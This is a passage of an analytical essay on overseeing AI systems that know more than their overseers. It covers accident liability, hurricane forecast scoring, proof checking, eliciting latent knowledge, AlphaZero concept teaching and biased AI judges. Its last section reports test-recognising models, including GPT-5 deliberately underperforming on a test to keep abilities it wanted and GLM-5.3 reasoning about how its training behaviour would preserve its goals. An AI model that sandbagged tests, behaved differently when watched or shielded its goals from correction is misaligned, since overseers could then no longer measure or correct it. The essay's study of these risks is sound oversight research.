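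The exceptions cover more than they first seem to. Engineers can often guard against the consequences of an error without knowing its cause. Anyone could have foreseen that a Cruise car's perception might fail after a collision, and the company could have programmed the car to stay still after hitting a person until someone had found out where that person was. Cruise tried to present the dragging as unpredictable, but that is perhaps true only of exactly how the car lost track of the woman beneath it. And once a strange error has happened, the company can hardly call the next one like it unforeseeable.

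It can still be hard to find one person to blame. A company may train a general vision model that another group adapts for a hospital, whose doctors then rely on it. Rathkopf and Heinrichs therefore recommend compensating victims in ways that don't require finding someone at fault, while continuing to try to hold careless people to account. They accept that some victims will want someone punished when nobody deserves it.

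Koopman and Widen's proposal would make compensation easier without requiring a court to decide what the engineers could have known. The German ethics commission wanted product liability to govern harm caused by computer drivers, so victims would usually have to show that the product was defective. For a complex neural network, that could take years and require expensive experts. If the law treats the computer as a driver, the victim of the red-light crash only has to show that the car ran the light, and the manufacturer pays. A court can compare the car with a careful person without understanding the software, so the comparison is useful even if the machine's vision works in a completely different way.

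Britain has gone further. The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 requires the insurer to compensate the victim if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, whether or not anyone was at fault. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever is legally responsible, such as the manufacturer. A pedestrian hit because Clear failed to detect them in broad daylight would not have to wait for an explanation of the error to be compensated.

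## Overseeing systems that know more than their overseers

A court can compare a robotaxi with a careful driver because careful drivers can see pedestrians, but it has no such comparison for a system that does something no person can do. *Prediction of cardiovascular risk factors from retinal fundus photographs via deep learning* (Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2018) describes a neural network trained on photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Given one photograph of a man's retina and one of a woman's, the network could tell which was which 97% of the time (an AUROC of 0.97). Doctors had not thought that a retina showed a patient's sex.

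An eye specialist who has to guess gets about half the photographs wrong. The idea of a non-human error doesn't help here, because no competent person would reliably have got any of them right. Error consistency doesn't help either, because the specialist is only guessing. A network that shared the specialist's errors would also be wrong about half the time, so there would be no advantage in using it.

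Measured reliability works well for predicting a patient's sex, because the answer is in the medical record. But Poplin and colleagues also had the network estimate each patient's risk of a heart attack or similar event in the next five years. Its AUROC for that was only 70%, and checking such a prediction takes five years. Researchers can avoid this wait by using old photographs of patients whose later history they know, provided that cameras, patients and treatments haven't changed much since.

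Acting on the prediction makes it harder to check. Suppose the network gives 1,000 patients a 20% risk, and 200 of them would have a heart attack if nobody intervened. Their doctors prescribe a drug that prevents a quarter of heart attacks, so only 150 patients have one. The network's estimate was right, but it now looks a third too high. A randomised trial could measure the drug's average benefit, but it couldn't identify the 50 patients whose heart attacks the drug prevented.

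| Question | When the true answer becomes available | What overseers can score |
|---|---|---|
| Is this proof valid? | At once, from a mechanical check | Every proof |
| Is this the retina of a man or a woman? | At once, from the medical record | Every answer |
| Where will this hurricane be in three days? | In three days | Every forecast |
| Will this patient have a heart attack within five years? | In five years, if nobody acts on the answer | Old cases, or a trial |
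| Did the drug save this patient? | Never | Only averages over groups |

How far an overseer can rely on measured reliability depends more on the row of this table than on how strangely the system works.

### Hurricanes

The US National Hurricane Center relies on a model whose reasoning its forecasters can't follow. According to Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, the center first used AI models in its daily work in 2025. During a storm it issues a forecast every six hours, with positions for 12 hours to five days ahead. After the season, it measures how far each forecast position was from where the storm actually went. It then compares the error with that of a simple baseline, which uses the storm's current motion and the tracks of past storms but no information about the current state of the atmosphere:

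skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

In 2025 the center's official Atlantic forecasts were off by an average of 20 nautical miles at 12 hours and 162 at five days. Their skill at 48 hours was 72%, meaning the average error was 28% of the baseline's. An AI model from Google DeepMind did slightly better than the official forecast at 12 to 72 hours. Its lead has since grown. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports that up to early September 2026 its track errors were as much as 30% smaller than the official ones at five days. Google DeepMind (2026) says that the model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts.

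Conventional models calculate a storm's path by solving equations for the motion of the atmosphere. The AI model instead relies on patterns it learned from past weather. James Franklin, formerly of the center, told Michigan Public (2025) that these patterns are too subtle for a person to extract. In Meszaros (2026), *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, the hurricane researcher Brian McNoldy admits to some discomfort with this, because meteorologists like to know why an answer is right. But they can compare every forecast with the storm's actual path within five days, so they can find out how often the model is right without knowing why.

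In October 2026, conventional models at first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model predicted the western Florida Panhandle, where the storm came ashore. The same model forecast the storm's strength less well than the center's own blend of models did. A European AI model had a worse version of this problem. It predicted storms' paths well but underestimated their strength so badly that Lowry rates it below a forecast based on climatology alone. In August 2026, its developers added a correction that cut the error by a factor of three when they tested it on the storms of 2025. They needed wind measurements to do this, but they did not need to make the model reason like a meteorologist.

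Even this record has limits. The 240 official Atlantic forecasts of 2025 came from only about a dozen storms, and forecasts of one storm made six hours apart are hardly independent. An unprecedented storm would raise the reference class problem again. The ground truth also involves some judgement, because analysts later smooth each storm's observed path and may move its centre by five or ten miles. That could matter for a 12-hour forecast, though it matters little for a five-day one.

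Hurricane forecasters still have a role alongside AI models. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett explains that AI and conventional models make different types of errors, which helps forecasters judge how uncertain a forecast is. He also says that the official forecast beats any single model, although DeepMind's model was slightly ahead at the shorter ranges in the National Hurricane Center's own figures for 2025. Forecasters also try to keep the forecast steady, because officials can't order an evacuation, cancel it six hours later and then order it again. A model's predicted track can swing back and forth from one run to the next, so the center changes its forecast gradually and knowingly gives up some accuracy.

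The philosopher Inkeri Koskinen would find this arrangement troubling. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, notes that scientists constantly depend on work they can't check. On a widely accepted view, this is reasonable only because they can trust one another, in the strong sense of trust that applies to people who can take responsibility. Scientists can also depend on an instrument under this view, as long as somebody understands how it works and answers for it. An opaque AI system can't take responsibility, and because nobody understands how it works, no responsible person can vouch for its inner workings either.

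The hurricane forecasters show how much of this gap a good record can fill. Nobody at the center can explain a particular DeepMind forecast, but the center tested the model before using it, publishes the errors, and takes responsibility for the official forecast. Someone accountable also decides how much accuracy to give up for steadiness, the sort of value judgement Koskinen says colleagues must be able to trust each other to make. Koskinen's objection is much stronger for the last two rows of the table, where people can't substitute a record of true answers for understanding.

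### Proofs

A mathematical proof can be even easier to check than a forecast. If its author writes it in a formal language, a program called a proof checker can confirm that every step follows from the earlier ones by a permitted rule. The checker is far simpler than the system that found the proof, and it works the same way whether a person or a machine wrote the proof.

In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. The conjecture said that a fairly short path of edges joins any two corners of a many-sided figure in any number of dimensions, and it had been one of the big open problems in optimisation (Huiberts 2026, *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*). The proof passed the checker Lean, so a mathematician could be certain that the conjecture is false even if they found the idea behind the proof baffling.

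A proof checker confirms only the statement that someone wrote down. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its AI model Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 software libraries. One result is that certain single-threaded test programs, built from a library for a type of computer chip, cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. This result does not cover larger inputs or multithreaded programs. An overseer can skip the proof but has to read the statement carefully to see what it covers.

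Proofs offer little help with vision because nobody can write down, as a property of pixel values, what it means for a picture to contain a pedestrian. Software can sometimes prove that no change below a certain size will alter a detector's answer to a particular picture. But if the detector missed a person in the original picture, the proof only guarantees that it will keep missing them under those changes.

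### Asking the system what it has detected

A system's internal calculations sometimes contain a fact that its overseers lack. The problem of getting that fact out is called eliciting latent knowledge, after the Alignment Research Center report *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). The report describes a hypothetical model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner that picks actions whose predicted pictures look good to people. Some of those actions make the pictures look good by tampering with the cameras.

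Their main example is a vault with a diamond in it. A thief could take the diamond and hang a photograph of it in front of the camera, and the guard's screen would look the same as before. To predict what the sensors will show next, the model may have to distinguish a diamond from a photograph of one. Its internal numbers would then depend on whether the diamond is still there, and in this limited sense it "knows" about the theft. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Gerlach's announcement of a talk by Christiano, gives the more ordinary example of a video model that works out the positions and speeds of objects to predict the next frame.

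The guard can't simply look up the answer among those numbers, because the model may divide up the world differently than the guard does. It may have no single number for "the diamond is in the vault", only thousands that track unnamed combinations of reflections, weights and motions. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider training a second component, the reporter, which receives the model's internal numbers and answers questions in ordinary language. People have to train it on cases where they know the answer.

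Two different reporters would do well on such examples. One translates what the model has detected into human terms. The other uses the same numbers to predict what a person watching the screen would believe, and outputs that prediction. Their answers match whenever the person would be right. When the thief hangs up the photograph, the first reports that the diamond is gone, while the second reports that nothing is wrong.

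If some of the training answers are mistaken, training favours the reporter that imitates people over the translator. Suppose people answer 10,000 questions and get 100 wrong without noticing. The translator answers every question correctly and scores 99%, while the imitator repeats people's mistakes and scores 100%.

Both sides of the dispute over vision have trouble with this case. The imitator errs exactly where its overseers do, so its error consistency with them is 1, and someone who wanted human-like errors would have to prefer it. Someone who wanted a low error rate would prefer it too if the only available ground truth were the overseers' own answers. A reliabilist can correctly reply that an error rate should count departures from the truth, but this doesn't give the guard another way to find out whether the diamond is there.

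Suppose a network's internal numbers respond to tumours too small for any radiologist to see. A reporter trained on radiologists' verdicts will learn to answer "no tumour" for those scans, however strongly the network responds to them. If some of the patients return with a tumour two years later, engineers can add their early scans to the training examples with the correct answer, and training will then penalise a reporter that imitates radiologists. But this works only for tumours that somebody eventually finds, and some of those will have started growing after the scan. Engineers who guard vaults could likewise tamper with their own cameras and check what the reporter answers, but this would test only the tricks they thought of.

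In his talk, Christiano makes the fairly modest claim that eliciting what a model knows would achieve much of what is needed to use powerful AI safely, even if it worked only in straightforward cases, where there is little doubt what the model knows or how to explain it to a person. The forum post *Unsupervised methods for concept discovery in AlphaZero* describes an experiment in which researchers tried to find concepts in a chess program without human labels. It also mentions Collin Burns's argument that such methods should still work on superhuman systems, at least in the average case.

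### Teaching grandmasters

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, set out to find concepts in AlphaZero that people don't have and teach them to top players. They published a revised version in PNAS in 2025.

They define a concept as a unit of knowledge and represent it as a direction among the network's internal numbers. To find one, they used the program's own search, which compares possible continuations of a game. They took the line of play that AlphaZero preferred and a line it rated lower, and looked for a list of weights *v*, with as few weights above zero in size as possible, such that

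*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ at every step

where *z*⁺ stands for the network's internal numbers in the preferred line and *z*⁻ for those in the other. Suppose the network described a position with only three numbers, and these were 4, 1 and 7 in the preferred line and 2, 1 and 9 in the other. A weight of 1 on the first number and 0 on the rest would give 4 against 2, so the first number might stand for something AlphaZero was trying to increase. In practice there are far more numbers and many steps to satisfy at once.

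Most directions found this way are of no use for teaching, so *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes two filters. The first kept only teachable concepts. The researchers showed examples of a concept to another AI agent that lacked it, and kept the concept if the agent then improved faster at such positions. The second filter removed concepts already present in human play. The researchers compared the network's internal numbers for positions from AlphaZero's games with those for positions from grandmasters' games, and kept concepts with information distinctive of AlphaZero's games.

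In one example, White's strongest pieces are ready to attack the exposed black king, and most players would press on by capturing a pawn or piece with the rook. AlphaZero instead pulls its queen back and regroups on the other side of the board. This takes the pressure off the king and gives Black time to prepare, but AlphaZero found no other plan that kept White's advantage. Schut and colleagues could describe the concept only roughly, as manoeuvres that span the whole board, and warned that any label oversimplifies it, so they taught it through examples.

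The students were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each solved a set of puzzles based on the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved a new set, for a total of 36 to 48 puzzles per player.

| | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| First grandmaster | 0% | 42% |
| Second | 33% | 58% |
| Third | 25% | 42% |
| Fourth | 38% | 44% |

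All four players improved, but they were tested on few puzzles. The percentages fit tests of 12 puzzles for the first three players and 16 for the fourth. If so, the fourth player's gain came from a single puzzle, and the four together went from 13 right answers out of 52 to 24. Chance alone would rarely produce such a rise if the two sets of puzzles were equally hard. But the study had no control group, so some of the gain may have come from getting used to the puzzles or from learning to expect a quiet, odd-looking move. Schut and colleagues also describe a case in which the teaching failed.

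Schut and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. This standard is sensible in chess because AlphaZero has proved its strength by winning games. They chose chess partly because a concept's usefulness is easier to verify there than in science or medicine. In a hospital, the same test would measure whether doctors had learned to agree with a program, and their agreement would be no achievement if nobody knew how often the program was right.

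Teaching also carries a risk that doesn't arise in chess. A radiologist who learns to read scans the way the program does may understand its answers better but also start to share its mistakes, and so stop catching them. It might be wise for a hospital to train only some of its radiologists this way.

Finally, the first filter discards every concept that the other AI agent couldn't learn from examples. That makes sense for a teacher, but an overseer would be at least as interested in the concepts that nobody can learn, because those are behind the decisions that people can't follow. Some of the world's best players had some success with AlphaZero's ideas, but most overseers are not among the best in the world at the machine's task.

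### AI judges

If people can't judge a system's answers, another AI system might be able to. Language models already commonly grade one another's work and label one another's training data. Whether an AI judge helps depends on how much its mistakes differ from those of the system it judges.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this with an extension of error consistency. The new score also takes account of which wrong answers the models gave and how confident they were. It starts from the chance that two models would give the same answer if each picked an option at random according to its own probabilities. For each question,

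agreement = sum over all options of *p*₁(option) × *p*₂(option)

and Goel and colleagues average this over all questions. They then subtract the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. If *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the average probabilities the two models give to the right option, and every question has *k* options, that is

*e* = *a*₁ · *a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁) · (1 − *a*₂) / (*k* − 1)

The last step uses the same formula as error consistency, (agreement − *e*) / (1 − *e*). If there are four options and both models put an average probability of 0.7 on the right one, *e* is 0.49 + 0.03, or 0.52. An observed agreement of 0.64 then gives a similarity of 0.25.

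Goel and colleagues then had nine language models judge the answers of 39 others to difficult questions, without access to the solutions. All nine gave higher marks to models that were more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this is deserved, because more accurate models also tend to resemble good judges. But when the researchers controlled for accuracy, every judge still showed a correlation of between 0.35 and 0.65. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the answers from a smaller model of its own family and 67% of those from a Llama model. Yet on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model was right 51% of the time and the smaller Qwen model 41%. Excluding a model from judging its own answers therefore doesn't remove the bias.

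Judges and the systems they judge may also be growing more alike. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 language models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. The mistakes were more alike in the more accurate groups. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which covers more than 350 models, also found that larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Both studies rely mostly on multiple-choice questions, and neither includes the models of 2026. The pattern is still a concern because people are most likely to let models do the judging when the systems become too good for people to judge.

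Another experiment in the same work is more encouraging for overseers who know less than the system. A larger model was trained on labels produced by a small task-specific model, including the wrong labels. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, the larger model's accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the small model's 79.2%. Training on correct labels would have raised it to 86.3%, so the imperfect labels gave about two thirds of the possible gain.

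The gain was larger when the two models were less alike. The small model got some questions right that the larger one would have got wrong even after training on true answers. After learning from the small model, the larger one answered 42% of these correctly, so it had evidently picked up something it could not have supplied itself. An overseer only has to be better than the system at some things. But the small models started out more accurate than the larger models they taught, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the overseer is worse at nearly every kind of question.

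This is an argument for keeping people involved in vision tasks, even where a program is more accurate than they are. Networks often share errors, so a second network may catch fewer of the first one's mistakes than a less accurate radiologist would. The argument depends on people seeing differently from the machine, so it weakens as the machine becomes more human-like.

### When a system can recognise a test

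All the tests discussed so far depend on a system behaving in use as it does under test. Engineers have good reason to expect this of a classifier, because it always gives the same answer to the same picture. Its test results can still mislead if the pictures in use are different, or if someone built it to cheat, as Volkswagen did with diesel cars whose software cut emissions when it detected a laboratory test. But nothing in a classifier's training rewards it for passing a test and then behaving differently in use.

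Language models that act as agents are different, because they can work out that they are being tested and adjust their behaviour. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, examined OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in 2025. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* lists cases in which the model deliberately did badly in a test because a good result would have led to the removal of abilities it needed for a long-term goal. GPT-5 was deceptive less often than an earlier model, and how often it was deceptive depended heavily on the goals the testers had given it.

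In October 2026, Apollo Research reported in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned, without prompting, about how its actions during training would affect future versions of itself. It seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted. Apollo Research warns that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals, since a model that behaves well in training to avoid being changed gives its developers nothing to correct.

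A model that recognises a test doesn't always do better on it. OpenAI describes models that recognised they were being tested on whether they would refuse dangerous instructions, but wrongly concluded that the testers would reward obedience. Such a model might behave more safely in use than it did on the test. By the end of one stage of training, some models reasoned about tests so elaborately that the researchers found it hard to tell whether a model thought it was being tested.

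An agent's ability to tell test tasks from real ones undermines the statistics of testing. When a detector makes no errors on a run of random images, the result puts an upper bound on its error rate. If such an agent completes 10,000 test tasks without doing harm, the same calculation limits only how often it does harm when it recognises a test. Another million tests of the same kind would give its overseers no information about how often it does harm the rest of the time.

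Overseers can try to watch how a system arrives at its actions as well as the actions themselves. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, presents a report that draws on 25 expert interviews to examine how such oversight could deteriorate as models improve. In December 2026, the institute reported that the most capable models are becoming harder to monitor.

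A system that takes in images can be either a classifier or an agent. Some general-purpose models accept images as well as text, and a hospital might use one as an agent, letting it read scans, order tests and report on its own performance. The hospital could not assume that the model would behave the same way when nobody was checking. Making the model more human-like would hardly help, because people also behave better when they know someone is watching.

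The most direct remedy is to make tests indistinguishable from ordinary work, for instance by scoring the system on a random sample of its real cases, chosen after it has handled them. A hospital could score the system's predictions of patients' sex this way, and a forecaster could score its predictions of hurricane tracks. The method would not work for judgments about whether a patient needed the drug, because there would still be no true answer to score against.
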